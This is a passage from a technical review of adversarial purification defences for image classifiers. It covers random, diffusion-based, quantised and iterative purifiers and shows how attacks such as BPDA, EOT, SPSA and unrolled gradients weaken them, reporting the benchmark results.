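Gao and colleagues argue that random preprocessing has a more basic flaw. A classifier is invariant to the preprocessing if no random draw changes the label it gives an image. Designers usually train the classifier on randomly processed images to keep clean accuracy high, which also makes it more invariant. If the classifier becomes perfectly invariant, the preprocessing never changes its labels and so cannot protect it.

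They prove this trade-off in a simple setting. Each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input, and the attacker may shift the input by 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The designers then retrain the classifier on the noisy inputs, which moves its threshold from 0 to 1, and take a vote of its predictions over many draws of the noise.

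| Stage | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Classifier retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack, shown in the third column. By that measure, noise helps until retraining and voting remove the benefit. The last column is the product of the two before it, which is robust accuracy in the usual sense, as a share of all inputs, and it is the same in every row. Noise makes the classifier misclassify more clean inputs, which leaves fewer correct ones for the attacker to change. With a smaller budget of 0.5, noise with a retrained classifier would lower the usual robust accuracy from 69.1% to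 63.8%.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 and ran a targeted attack at 8/255. Before the classifier was trained on noisy images, the attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time, but clean accuracy was 14.7%, little better than guessing among ten classes. Training on noisy images raised clean accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. Most images still resisted the attack, but it had to produce a chosen label, which is harder than causing any error.

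The proof leaves out one way randomness might help. With a single input value, the best attack is to push towards the threshold, whatever the draw. In the coin example, the best attack depends on the toss, so an attacker who does not know the result does worse than one who does.

Gao and colleagues expected their argument to apply to Nie and colleagues' diffusion purifier, where adding noise reduces invariance and denoising restores it. They could not test this because attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours. According to Liu and Wei, later attacks with full gradients and EOT still left the purifier with about 46% accuracy, whereas perfect invariance would imply complete failure.

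A companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), acknowledges that randomness hinders black-box attackers who can make only a few queries, because it adds noise to their search. It reports no evidence that random preprocessing works against white-box attackers, except when randomised smoothing is used for certificates.

### Fixing the defender's draws

Liu and colleagues tested how much a diffusion purifier's defense depends on keeping its random draws secret by giving those draws to the attacker. The attacker and defender used the same random numbers for each image, which makes the purifier a fixed function. This attacker is stronger than the usual white-box attacker, who knows the distribution of the draws but not their values. The assumption is realistic if the seed of the random number generator leaks or is predictable.

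The experiment used a DDPM version of Nie and colleagues' purifier on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, attacked with 20 steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracy on the unattacked images was 85.94%.

| Random numbers the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, averaging over ten draws per step | 47.27% |
| The noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
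| Both | 16.80% |

Nie and colleagues attributed the purifier's robustness mainly to the initial noise. That noise is present in every row, yet accuracy fell to 16.80% once the attacker could predict all the random draws. Knowing only the initial noise hardly helped the attacker against the DDPM version, but it removed nearly all the robustness of the DDIM version, which has no other source of randomness.

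Liu and Wei ran a similar test and found 59.3% accuracy under PGD with EOT and 23.7% with fixed draws. On ImageNet at 4/255, where they used approximate gradients (BPDA), the figures were 59.0% and 29.5%. In both teams' tests, at least half of the measured robustness disappeared when the attacker knew the draws.

They interpret the missing part differently. Liu and colleagues regard it as real protection, because the attacker cannot find one perturbation that works well for every set of random numbers the purifier might draw. To test this, they computed a one-step perturbation from the average gradient over 128 known sets. It raised the loss much less than a perturbation computed for the exact set in use. A one-step test is weak evidence, however, because a longer search might find a perturbation that works on more of the sets.

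Liu and Wei count only the accuracy under fixed draws as genuine and attribute the rest to gradient masking. They describe EOT as a transfer attack because it optimises against the average of many purifiers, while the defender uses only one. The average correlation was only 0.08 between perturbations computed for two different draws, and 0.17 between an EOT perturbation and the one computed for a known draw.

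Both descriptions can be true, as in the coin example. If the best perturbations for different draws have little in common, an attacker who cannot predict the draw is at a disadvantage on a single attempt. Carlini and colleagues also allow a defender to keep fresh random numbers secret. But a low correlation does not rule out a perturbation that works moderately well on most draws and that EOT failed to find.

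Using 200 steps and 20 draws per step, Liu and colleagues reduced the 47.27% figure to 41.02%, and an even stronger attack might reduce it further. The true single-draw accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the draws is therefore at most about 41%. It is at least as high as the true accuracy against an attacker who knows them, but 16.80% is only an upper limit on that accuracy, because the fixed-draw attack also ran for only 20 steps. Neither figure measures accuracy after repeated attempts, which depends on how often each attacked image fails.

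### Removing the randomness: PurSAMERE

*PurSAMERE* avoids the dispute by making the purifier deterministic, so single-draw, vote and repeated-attempt accuracy are the same. But any adversarial image that works once will then work every time.

The purifier searches near the input for an image x that minimises the expected reconstruction error,

R(x) = average over ξ of ‖ ξ + σ · s(x + σ·ξ) ‖²

Here s is a trained network whose output points from a noisy image towards more probable images, and −σ·s is its estimate of the added noise ξ. R is therefore the average squared error of that estimate. The search favours images whose error stays low even after a small shift, to avoid narrow dips in the error caused by flaws in the network. It works through 232 noise levels, with four noise samples at each, and uses the same samples every time.

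On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the purifier allowed to move an image by up to 3 in L2 distance, accuracy was 85.68% on clean images and 69.08% against an attacker who knew the random seeds. With a limit of 2, clean accuracy rose to 91.18% but robust accuracy fell to 48.17%.

The paper compares its 69.08% with Liu and colleagues' 16.80%. Both attackers knew the random draws, but the attack on PurSAMERE had worse gradients. Liu and colleagues ran PGD on the diffusion purifier itself, while the attack on PurSAMERE used BPDA and computed gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. That approximation is crude because the purifier can move an image by an L2 distance of 3, while a perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74.

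Increasing the attack from 20 to 200 steps lowered accuracy only to 67.9%, measured on 1,000 images. This suggests that more steps of the same kind would not help the attack much, but it does not test better gradients. Those were enough to break CLIPure, which also optimises each image on arrival. *PurSAMERE* says its deterministic test gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy, but 69.08% is an upper bound, like any accuracy measured under attack.

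### Adding more noise: NADD

*NADD* takes the opposite approach. Most diffusion purifiers limit the noise they add, because too much of it erases the subject of the picture. *NADD* adds much more and then pulls the image back towards its input during denoising. The target of this correction is

x + r · v / ‖v‖

where v is a random direction and r is a random distance between a minimum and a maximum. The minimum is meant to keep the output from landing on the attacked image itself, and the maximum to preserve its content. The correction weakens as denoising proceeds and stops before the end. The sampler can also add fresh noise at each denoising step.

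The early stop is essential. When the correction continued to the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier restored its input so faithfully that it rebuilt the attacker's perturbation too, as Gao and colleagues' argument would predict.

On ImageNet at 4/255, *NADD* reports 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier purifier in its comparison had 42.15% robust accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the sampling error on 512 images. The attacker was white-box but did not know the purifier's random draws. *NADD* follows the test protocol in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), which defines a white-box attacker as one who can obtain any information about the defender and classifier, including the weights.

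Testing with AutoAttack probably makes the result look better than it is. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *NADD* scored 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Adversarially trained classifiers of the same size scored about 65% to 66% under PGD. The ImageNet record has no matching PGD figure, so a similar drop is possible there.

*NADD* states that its gains do not rely on obfuscated gradients, yet conjectures that more noise helps to deceive white-box attackers. Athalye and colleagues define gradients that vary with the defender's random draws as one form of obfuscation. A test with the draws fixed would separate this effect from the actual removal of perturbations, but *NADD*'s main experiments do not include one.

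Liu and Wei's results give some independent support for using more noise. With the random draws fixed, their DDPM purifier had 0.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it added 10 steps of noise, 8.6% with 50, 23.7% with 100 and 35.3% with 150. The attacker knew every random number in these tests, so unpredictability cannot explain the improvement. Liu and Wei attribute it to the purifier shrinking differences between nearby images more at higher noise levels. With 100 steps of noise, it reduced small random changes to about 23% of their original size.

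## Purifiers that make discrete selections

Some purifiers round numbers or pick one option from a list. A small change to the image usually leaves the choice the same, so the attacker gets no gradient, whereas random draws only make the gradient noisy. Some designers have presented this as a barrier to attack. Whether it protects the classifier depends on how large a change is needed to alter the choice, which the gradient does not measure.

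### Rounding, codebooks and the best of several reconstructions

Image compressors round values to whole numbers. JPEG splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed constant and rounds the result. Learned compressors such as Hyperprior round a code that a neural network has computed, so if one value in the code is 2.3, the decoder receives 2.

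Vector quantisation selects from a learned list instead. The encoder of a vector-quantised autoencoder (VQ-VAE) produces one vector z for each region of the image, and the quantiser replaces z with the nearest entry in a codebook of K vectors:

q(z) = cₖ, where k is the index that minimises ‖ z − cₖ ‖

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, encode each CIFAR-10 image as an 8-by-8 grid of vectors and use a codebook of 512 entries. An image thus becomes 64 choices of 9 bits each, or 576 bits, compared with 24,576 bits for the original. The encoder, decoder and codebook learn together by minimising

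‖ x − x̂ ‖² + ‖ sg[z] − cₖ ‖² + β · ‖ z − sg[cₖ] ‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction and sg[ ] tells the training procedure to treat a quantity as fixed. The second term moves the chosen codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the third moves the encoder's output towards the entry. Branch and colleagues set β to 0.25 and add a discriminator, as in a GAN, to keep the reconstructions sharp.

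Other purifiers make several complete reconstructions and keep the one closest to the input. PuVAE makes one for each class, and Defense-GAN makes one from each random starting code.

### Why the gradient disappears

Rounding turns both 2.3 and 2.31 into 2. The output does not change between them, so the derivative there is zero. At 2.5 the output jumps from 2 to 3, so the derivative does not exist at that point.

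A codebook behaves the same way in more dimensions. The vectors nearest to one entry form that entry's cell. The quantiser returns the same entry everywhere inside the cell, so its derivative there is zero in every direction. The output jumps at the boundary between two cells, where two entries are equally near. Boundaries have no volume, so a code almost never lies exactly on one.

The classifier's input depends on the image only through the selected entries, so by the chain rule, a zero derivative in the quantiser makes the gradient through the purifier and classifier together zero. PGD updates the image using the sign of this gradient, which is also zero, so the image stays at its starting point.

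Choosing among reconstructions has a milder effect on the gradient. The purifier selects the same candidate throughout a region of input space, but that reconstruction usually still varies with the image, so the gradient is not zero. An attacker can use it to predict how the selected reconstruction will change, but not whether the purifier is about to select a different one.

In both designs, the attacker can also target the selection directly without differentiating it, because the distances that determine it vary smoothly with the image. The attacker can make the purifier choose a particular candidate by lowering that candidate's distance until it is the smallest, or make a VQ-VAE choose a particular codebook entry by moving the encoder's output towards that entry.

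### The straight-through estimator

The same missing gradient is a problem when training a VQ-VAE, because the encoder cannot learn from a derivative of zero. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which applies the real quantiser in the forward pass but treats it as the identity function when computing gradients. The gradient at the selected entry therefore passes unchanged to the encoder.

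An attacker can also use the straight-through derivative. Suppose the input is a single number x, the encoder computes 2x, the codebook is {0, 1} and the decoder returns the selected entry. With x = 0.2 the code is 0.4, which is nearer to 0 than to 1, so the output is 0. The attacker wants an output of 1. The true derivative is 0, so it doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower x. The straight-through derivative is 2, the encoder's own derivative. Since it is positive, the attacker raises x. In steps of 0.02, x goes to 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26. The third step brings the code to 0.52, which is nearer to 1, and the output becomes 1.

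### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues turned this idea into a general attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They call missing or incorrect gradients "shattered". The attacker picks a smooth function h that resembles the purifier g, then repeats four steps:

1. Run the real purifier and classifier on the current image, to get u = g(x) and the loss.
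2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image u, which needs only the classifier.
3. Pass that gradient back through h instead of g.
4. Take a PGD step and return to the first step with the new image.

The simplest stand-in is the identity. The third step then leaves the gradient unchanged, so the attacker applies the classifier's gradient at g(x) to x. An oblivious attack instead evaluates the gradient at x and never runs the purifier.

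The real purifier has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. With the real purifier in the forward pass, the attacker measures the loss of the actual system, and only the direction of each step is approximate. Because the direction is approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

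### Hyperprior

The clearest case is in *Keep It Real*, the study of image compressors as purifiers. For each compressor, it compares a gradient taken through the compressor with two stand-ins. One replaces the whole compressor with the identity, which the study calls a straight-through attack. The other uses a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255.

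| Compressor | Clean images | Gradient through the compressor | Identity stand-in | U-Net stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% (smooth version) | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

An evaluator who used only the gradient through Hyperprior would have concluded that Hyperprior stopped the attack completely. Attacks using the identity stand-in, which needs no training and no knowledge of Hyperprior's weights, removed most of the classifier's accuracy, and attacks using the U-Net removed nearly all of it. With a vision transformer as the classifier, accuracy fell to 1.72% with the identity stand-in and 0.20% with the U-Net.

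The U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the others for ten, so part of its lead over the identity may come from the extra steps. The attack using Hyperprior's own gradients had still achieved nothing after 400 steps, so a shortage of steps does not explain its failure.

Rounding alone does not explain that failure either, because HiFiC and CRDR also quantise their codes, yet their own gradients worked better than both stand-ins. How the software handles the rounding step when it computes gradients can matter as much as the rounding itself. An evaluator therefore has to check whether the gradients are useful rather than infer it from the design.

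The researchers trained the U-Net to predict the compressor's output for each image, using an L1 loss and 20 passes through the data. They used each batch four times, once clean and three times with added noise, so that the U-Net would also imitate the compressor on perturbed images. An attacker needs only the compressor's outputs to train such a network, so hiding the compressor's weights would not have protected Hyperprior.

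### When a stand-in misleads the attacker

Attacks that treated the compressor as the identity worked best on Hyperprior and JPEG, the two compressors that reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images the least. These two probably change images the least, so the approximation introduces only a small error. With CRDR, the classifier kept more than nine tenths of its clean accuracy under this attack.

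*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images, whereas JPEG and simple blurring filters mostly preserve their input. The identity is therefore a poorer approximation of a diffusion purifier. The team computed perturbations on a short diffusion purifier, using either its true gradients or the identity in their place, and tested the perturbed images on other purifiers at 4/255. Against Nie and colleagues' diffusion purifier, the perturbations fooled the classifier on 63.6% of images with true gradients and 15.8% with the identity. Against JPEG, they fooled it on 82.2% and 54.2% respectively.

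Both attacks used the same purifier, budget and number of steps, so any difference between their transfer rates comes from the choice of gradient. Because the rates are for transfer from one purifier to another, they do not measure how well BPDA works when the attacker runs the target purifier's forward pass.

BPDA with the identity needs the purifier's derivatives to resemble those of the identity, and a purifier can reproduce clean data perfectly without meeting this condition. The earlier linear purifier, (x₁ − 5·x₂, 0), is an example. With the classifier score x₁ + 3·x₂, the identity stand-in gives the gradient (1, 3), so the attacker lowers both values. At a budget of 0.2, this changes (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.2), which the purifier maps to (1.8, 0), and the label stays correct. The true gradient, (1, −5), leads the attacker to (0.8, 0.2), which gets the wrong label.

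Attacks that use a trained stand-in for the purifier can also fail. *Keep It Real* trained a U-Net to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it to attack 100 images at 8/255. The attack did not reduce accuracy, which was 69% under attack and 68% without it. The purifier's output for the same image varies visibly between runs, but the U-Net gives only one output for each input, and the researchers think it failed to capture that variation. This experiment alone took about 2,000 GPU hours.

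Sometimes the best stand-in for a purifier's gradients comes from a variant of the same purifier. With CRDR at its maximum realism setting, an attack at 8/255 using the compressor's own gradients left about 24% accuracy. Gradients from an intermediate setting lowered accuracy to 21.18%, but gradients from the lowest setting left it at 28.82%. The intermediate setting was probably similar enough to the maximum for its gradients to be relevant, and those gradients were probably somewhat easier to follow.

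Evaluators should be careful about inferring gradient masking from such comparisons. At 16/255, the U-Net attack left CRDR with 7.98% accuracy, while the attack using true gradients left it with 13.93%. *Keep It Real* suggests that true gradients become less effective on such heavily altered images. But the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the true-gradient attack for only 10. When the true-gradient attack also ran for 100 steps, on a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy fell to 2.54%.

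### Soft relaxation

Instead of ignoring the selection, an attacker can blur it. A soft codebook lookup returns a weighted average of all the entries, with most of the weight on the nearest:

q_soft(z) = Σₖ wₖ · cₖ, where wₖ = exp( −‖z − cₖ‖² / T ) / Σⱼ exp( −‖z − cⱼ‖² / T )

The temperature T controls how much the average blends the codebook entries. As T approaches zero, the average approaches the nearest entry. The weights vary smoothly with z, so the gradient shows which entries gain weight as z changes. The same formula works for choosing among reconstructions, with candidate images replacing the codebook entries and their distances from the input replacing ‖z − cₖ‖.

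The temperature is hard to choose. In the one-dimensional example, the code is 0.4 and the real output is 0. With T = 1, the soft output is 0.45, which is far from the real output. With T = 0.1, it is 0.12, and its derivative with respect to the code is about 2.1, which an attack can use. With T = 0.01, the soft output is almost exactly 0, but the derivative is only about 0.0000004. PGD can still use the sign of this derivative, but in a deep network, rounding errors may be larger than a derivative this small. An attacker can start with a high temperature and lower it gradually, or use the soft version only for the backward pass, as in BPDA.

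Shin and Song introduced a differentiable approximation of JPEG's rounding in 2017, and *Keep It Real* used their approach for the JPEG gradient in the table above. After 400 steps, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 8.72% to 0.26%, with the 0.26% measured on 5,000 images.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can't find a good stand-in can treat the purifier and classifier as a sealed box and estimate the slope from outputs alone. Uesato and colleagues did this with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). Let F(x) be the loss of the complete system, v a vector whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random, and h a small distance. One estimate of the gradient is

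[ F(x + h·v) − F(x − h·v) ] / (2h) · v

Each estimate requires two runs of the purifier and classifier and no derivatives, and the attack averages many of them per step.

SPSA can detect a jump because it compares points a finite distance apart, whereas a derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood. In the one-dimensional example with h = 0.01, SPSA compares the outputs at x = 0.19 and x = 0.21, which are both 0, so the estimated slope is 0. With h = 0.1, it compares the outputs at x = 0.1 and x = 0.3, which are 0 and 1, so the estimated slope is 5. An image has thousands of rounded values, so even a short move usually pushes some of them across a boundary and changes the loss.

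Uesato and colleagues tested JPEG compression on ImageNet in 2018, at a budget of 2/255. Perturbations computed on the bare classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%, but only to 15% with JPEG in front. Running SPSA on JPEG and the classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%, so JPEG provided no protection at that budget. The 15% came from testing it with perturbations computed without JPEG. They regarded JPEG as one of the weaker purifiers of its time and chose it because the flaw in its evaluation was easy to see.

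They also point out that it is easy to make a classifier non-differentiable without making it more robust. For example, replacing the softmax with a rule that gives the top class a probability of 1 and every other class 0 removes the useful gradient, but the classifier still mislabels the same images.

SPSA's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. Uesato and colleagues describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks, and a slow purifier makes the attack slower still. They tested SPSA on PixelDefend, which runs an optimisation on every image, and reduced accuracy from 75% to 10%, but warn that a search with more computation might have found further adversarial images. The attacker must also choose the distance h carefully, because few selections change if it is too small, and the estimate describes images unlike the one under attack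 if it is too large.

### How far an image is from the next cell

A selection can also give real protection. Let z be the code for an image and m the distance from z to the nearest boundary of its cell. Let L be the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two images. A perturbation δ then moves the code by at most L · ‖δ‖. If this is less than m, the code stays in its cell, the quantiser picks the same entry and the purifier's output is exactly the same. So no perturbation smaller than

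m / L

can alter the output, whichever attack produced it. For a codebook, the distance from z to the boundary between its own entry cₖ and another entry cⱼ is

( ‖z − cⱼ‖² − ‖z − cₖ‖² ) / ( 2 · ‖cⱼ − cₖ‖ )

and m is the smallest of these distances over all j. If the code contains several vectors, m is the smallest distance for any of them.

In the one-dimensional example, x = 0.2 gives a code of 0.4. The boundary between the entries 0 and 1 is at 0.5, so m is 0.1. The encoder doubles distances, so L is 2 and the radius is 0.05. Any x strictly between 0.15 and 0.25 is therefore guaranteed to give the output 0. Just past 0.25, the output jumps to 1. Without the quantiser, moving x from 0.2 to 0.25 would raise the output only from 0.4 to 0.5. The quantiser removes changes that stay inside the cell and enlarges those that cross its boundary.

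The gradient does not determine this radius, since it is zero both at x = 0.2, where the radius is 0.05, and at x = 0.249, where the radius is 0.001. An attack that stalls because the gradient is zero is therefore not evidence of stability. A large m/L would be evidence of stability even if every attack had perfect gradients.

This argument gives a certificate only if L is a proven upper limit. Such limits tend to be large for deep encoders, which makes the guaranteed radius tiny. Increasing m does not enlarge the radius if L grows by the same factor. For example, if the encoder computed 20x and the codebook were {0, 10}, m would grow from 0.1 to 1, but L would grow from 2 to 20 and the radius would still be 0.05.

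A long code is also much harder to keep fixed than a single number. Suppose an image has 64 code values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each with a boundary at 0.5, and an attacker can move any one of them by 0.1. Each value has a 20% chance of being within 0.1 of its boundary. If the values are independent, the chance that none is that close is 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million. The attacker can therefore almost always change at least one selection. Whether the label changes then depends on how many selections they can change at once and how strongly those changes affect the outputs of the decoder and classifier.

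Coarser cells have larger margins but discard more of the image. Hyperprior's high clean accuracy suggests that it rounds finely, which would let most of a perturbation through. That would explain why it had almost no robustness once attackers had a usable gradient.

### Defences built on quantised codes

Designers have used discrete codes as defences in several fields. *ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) and *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience* (Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) use them to protect image classifiers. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses them to protect agents that play games and control simulated robots. Branch and colleagues used their VQ-VAE to clean training data. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation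 of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) applies a VQ-VAE to radio signals.

| Defence | Discrete code | Attacks reported | Attack adapted to the selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 12 bits per pixel | FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner | No |
| Kyatham and colleagues | 64 bits per image | Standard attacks, and BPDA with a soft quantiser | Yes |
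| Luu and colleagues | Usually 4 to 16 levels per input value | Random noise, ten-step PGD | None described |
| Branch and colleagues | 64 choices from 512 entries | Three data-poisoning attacks | No |
| Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic | 64 choices from 128 entries | FGSM, PGD | No |

Only Kyatham and colleagues report an attack built for the quantiser. Their encoder produces 64 numbers, and each becomes +1 if it lies between −0.674 and 0.674 and −1 otherwise. They write that the gradient at this layer is either zero or undefined, which makes a gradient attack impossible. Yet they then attack it with BPDA, using the smooth function

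(η² − z²) / ( c + |η² − z²| ), with η = 0.674

which equals the real quantiser when c is 0 and becomes smoother as c grows. They report that their purifier outperformed earlier defences in several cases. This was a suitable kind of test, but a single stand-in is a limited one. An attacker could also vary c, use SPSA, or push the encoder's outputs directly across the thresholds.

Kyatham and colleagues support the design with a version of the margin argument. A training penalty encourages the encoder to have a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. They take a perturbation of size 0.3, infer that each code value moves by at most 0.03, and calculate a probability of about 0.1% that six of the 64 bits flip. However, the penalty uses the L2 norm, while 0.3 is the L-infinity budget of their FGSM attack. Changing all 784 values of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, which could move a code value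 by 0.84. That is more than the distance from 0 to either threshold, so the argument gives no guarantee for a +1 bit at this budget. The penalty also does not enforce the Lipschitz constant that the calculation assumes.

ComDefend's training is meant to enlarge the margin. Jia and colleagues add strong Gaussian noise to the code just before a function that maps each value to between 0 and 1. With this noise, the encoder learns to produce large positive or negative values, so rounding the function's outputs to 0 or 1 loses little. A small penalty on the size of the code discourages the encoder from scaling up all the values, but nothing in the training limits L directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 84% under FGSM and 41% under its iterative version, although neither attack was designed to account for the compressor.

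Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe their attacks as white-box, but their formulas for attacking the purified system use the gradient of the classifier alone, so the attacker is oblivious in this report's terms. At a perturbation size of 0.1, PGD reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to about 33%. Purifying with an ordinary variational autoencoder raised it to 54%, and the VQ-VAE raised it to over 95%. The discrete code therefore removed more of the perturbation, but the perturbation was not designed to survive it. The quantiser also picks codebook entries at random, favouring near ones, so a white-box test would need to average over draws (EOT) as well as use a stand-in for the quantiser's gradient.

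Luu and colleagues quantise each input value separately, without an encoder, so L is 1 and the margin argument applies directly to the input. If no perturbation within the budget can move a value out of its cell, the agent receives the same value as before. In the game Freeway, PGD at 3/255 reduced an ordinary agent's score from 33.9 to 0, while an agent with four learned levels per pixel scored 32.9 under the same attack. Evenly spaced levels scored 32.7, so the coarseness of the code mattered more than learning the levels.

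In Pong, quantisation failed to protect the agent against perturbations of up to 10/255. The quantised agent's score fell from the maximum of 21.0 to −20.3, close to the minimum of −21. If the four levels were evenly spaced and pixel values evenly spread, an attacker could change the level of about 24% of the pixels with perturbations of this size. An attack can therefore succeed even when many pixels cannot change level.

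Branch and colleagues study data poisoning, a different threat in which an attacker alters about 1% of the training images so that the trained classifier makes an error the attacker has chosen. Their purifier reduced the success rates of two poisoning attacks from 44% and 46% to 0%, and that of a third from 44% to 1.64%. They argue that a perturbation cannot precisely control which codebook entries the quantiser selects. But an attacker who has the encoder and the codebook can compute the selections and optimise for them, and none of the three attacks did so. JPEG compression reduced the success rates to 0%, 0% and 1.78% in the same tests, so poisons that aren't optimised against the purifier are easy to remove, even with a method that white-box attackers have broken.

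## Purifiers that run many steps

Some purifiers repeat one operation dozens or hundreds of times for every image. If each repetition is smooth, a gradient exists, but an attacker has to propagate it back through all of them. The gradient can shrink or grow enormously along the way, and computing it can fill a graphics card's memory. Designers have cited these problems as reasons why attacking the purifier and classifier together would be impractical.

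### PixelDefend

PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable an image is, given the images it was trained on. The purifier searches for the most probable image within a fixed distance of its input. It sets the pixels one by one, giving each the permitted value that makes the image most probable, so PixelCNN runs once per pixel.

Song and colleagues reported that PixelDefend gave an ordinary classifier 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They dismissed end-to-end attacks, arguing that the gradient would vanish in the unrolled search and that the computation would be too heavy. Two teams broke PixelDefend in 2018 without differentiating the search.

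PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy against one-step perturbations computed on the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 10% with SPSA, a gradient-free search. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 9% with a classifier that was 95% accurate on clean images. They also found that putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier added no robustness.

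Both teams attacked modified rebuilds of the original. Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of PixelCNN, and Uesato and colleagues replaced the pixel-by-pixel search with gradient steps to save time. But the two unrelated attacks gave results within a point of each other, so a quirk of one implementation is unlikely to explain them.

### APuDAE and the claim that its loop has no derivative

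Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, built a loop around an autoencoder D trained to remove Gaussian noise. Their purifier, APuDAE, does not hand D's output to the classifier, because D blurs the picture. It adjusts the input itself to lower the reconstruction error:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − α · ∇E(xᵢ), where E(x) = ‖ x − D(x) ‖²

The loop starts from the input image and takes 12 to 18 steps in most of the tests. Variants add momentum, add random noise at each step, or stop adjusting an image once its error is no higher than the average for clean images.

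On CIFAR-10, a single pass through D gave 79.0% accuracy on clean images and 36.7% under an iterative attack on the classifier alone. The variant of the loop that did best under this attack gave 90.8% on clean images and 72.9% under the attack.

Kalaria and colleagues call the loop non-differentiable and argue that an attacker therefore cannot attack it directly. But a gradient step is a differentiable function of x wherever E has second derivatives. Its Jacobian is

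I − α · H(xᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and H, the Hessian, is the table of E's second derivatives. An attacker can unroll the loop, treating 15 steps as 15 extra layers, and multiply the Jacobians together. Standard software does this without ever writing out H.

The autoencoder's piecewise-linear ReLU units do not prevent this. Ignoring the final sigmoid layer, D is linear on each piece, with Jacobian K, and the squared error has the Hessian 2(I − K)ᵀ(I − K), which is zero only if D copies its input exactly. The momentum and added noise are also differentiable once the attacker fixes the random draws.

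Kalaria and colleagues tried two attacks designed for their purifier. The first approximated the loop with a single pass through the autoencoder, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack was 68.0%. The second added the reconstruction error to the attack's loss. Neither attack unrolled the loop, so the tests give little support to the claim that unrolling would fail.

### How the gradient vanishes or explodes

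If the input is a single value x, with E(x) = x² near zero and α = 0.1, the gradient is 2x and each step multiplies x by 0.8. The derivative of the output with respect to the input is 0.8¹⁵, or about 0.035, after 15 steps and about 0.0000000002 after 100. If E(x) = −x² instead, so that E curves downwards, each step multiplies x by 1.2, and the derivative is about 15 after 15 steps and about 80 million after 100.

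A vanishing derivative can reflect real purification. If E(x) = x² across the whole budget, the loop removes 96.5% of any perturbation in 15 steps, and no attack can change that. But the derivative is misleading when E has several valleys. If E has valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge at 0, then given enough steps, an input of 0.1 ends near +1 and an input of −0.1 ends near −1. The derivative at 0.1 is almost zero because nearby inputs end in the same place, yet changing the input by 0.2 can send the output to the other valley. The derivative is misleading in the same way for a codebook, which has cells instead of valleys.

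As with the soft codebook, PGD can still use the sign of a very small gradient until rounding errors exceed the gradient itself. An attacker can also avoid the loop by searching only among images that the purifier would leave unchanged, as Athalye and colleagues did in their on-surface attack on Defense-GAN. Here, those images are at the bottoms of the valleys. In the APuDAE variant with a threshold, every image whose error is below the threshold passes through unchanged.

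### Diffusion purifiers and memory

DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, has a much longer chain. On CIFAR-10 it adds the amount of noise that corresponds to 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 steps, then removes it. In the DDPM version, one denoising step is

xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − (1 − αₜ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n(xₜ, t) ) / √αₜ + σₜ · z

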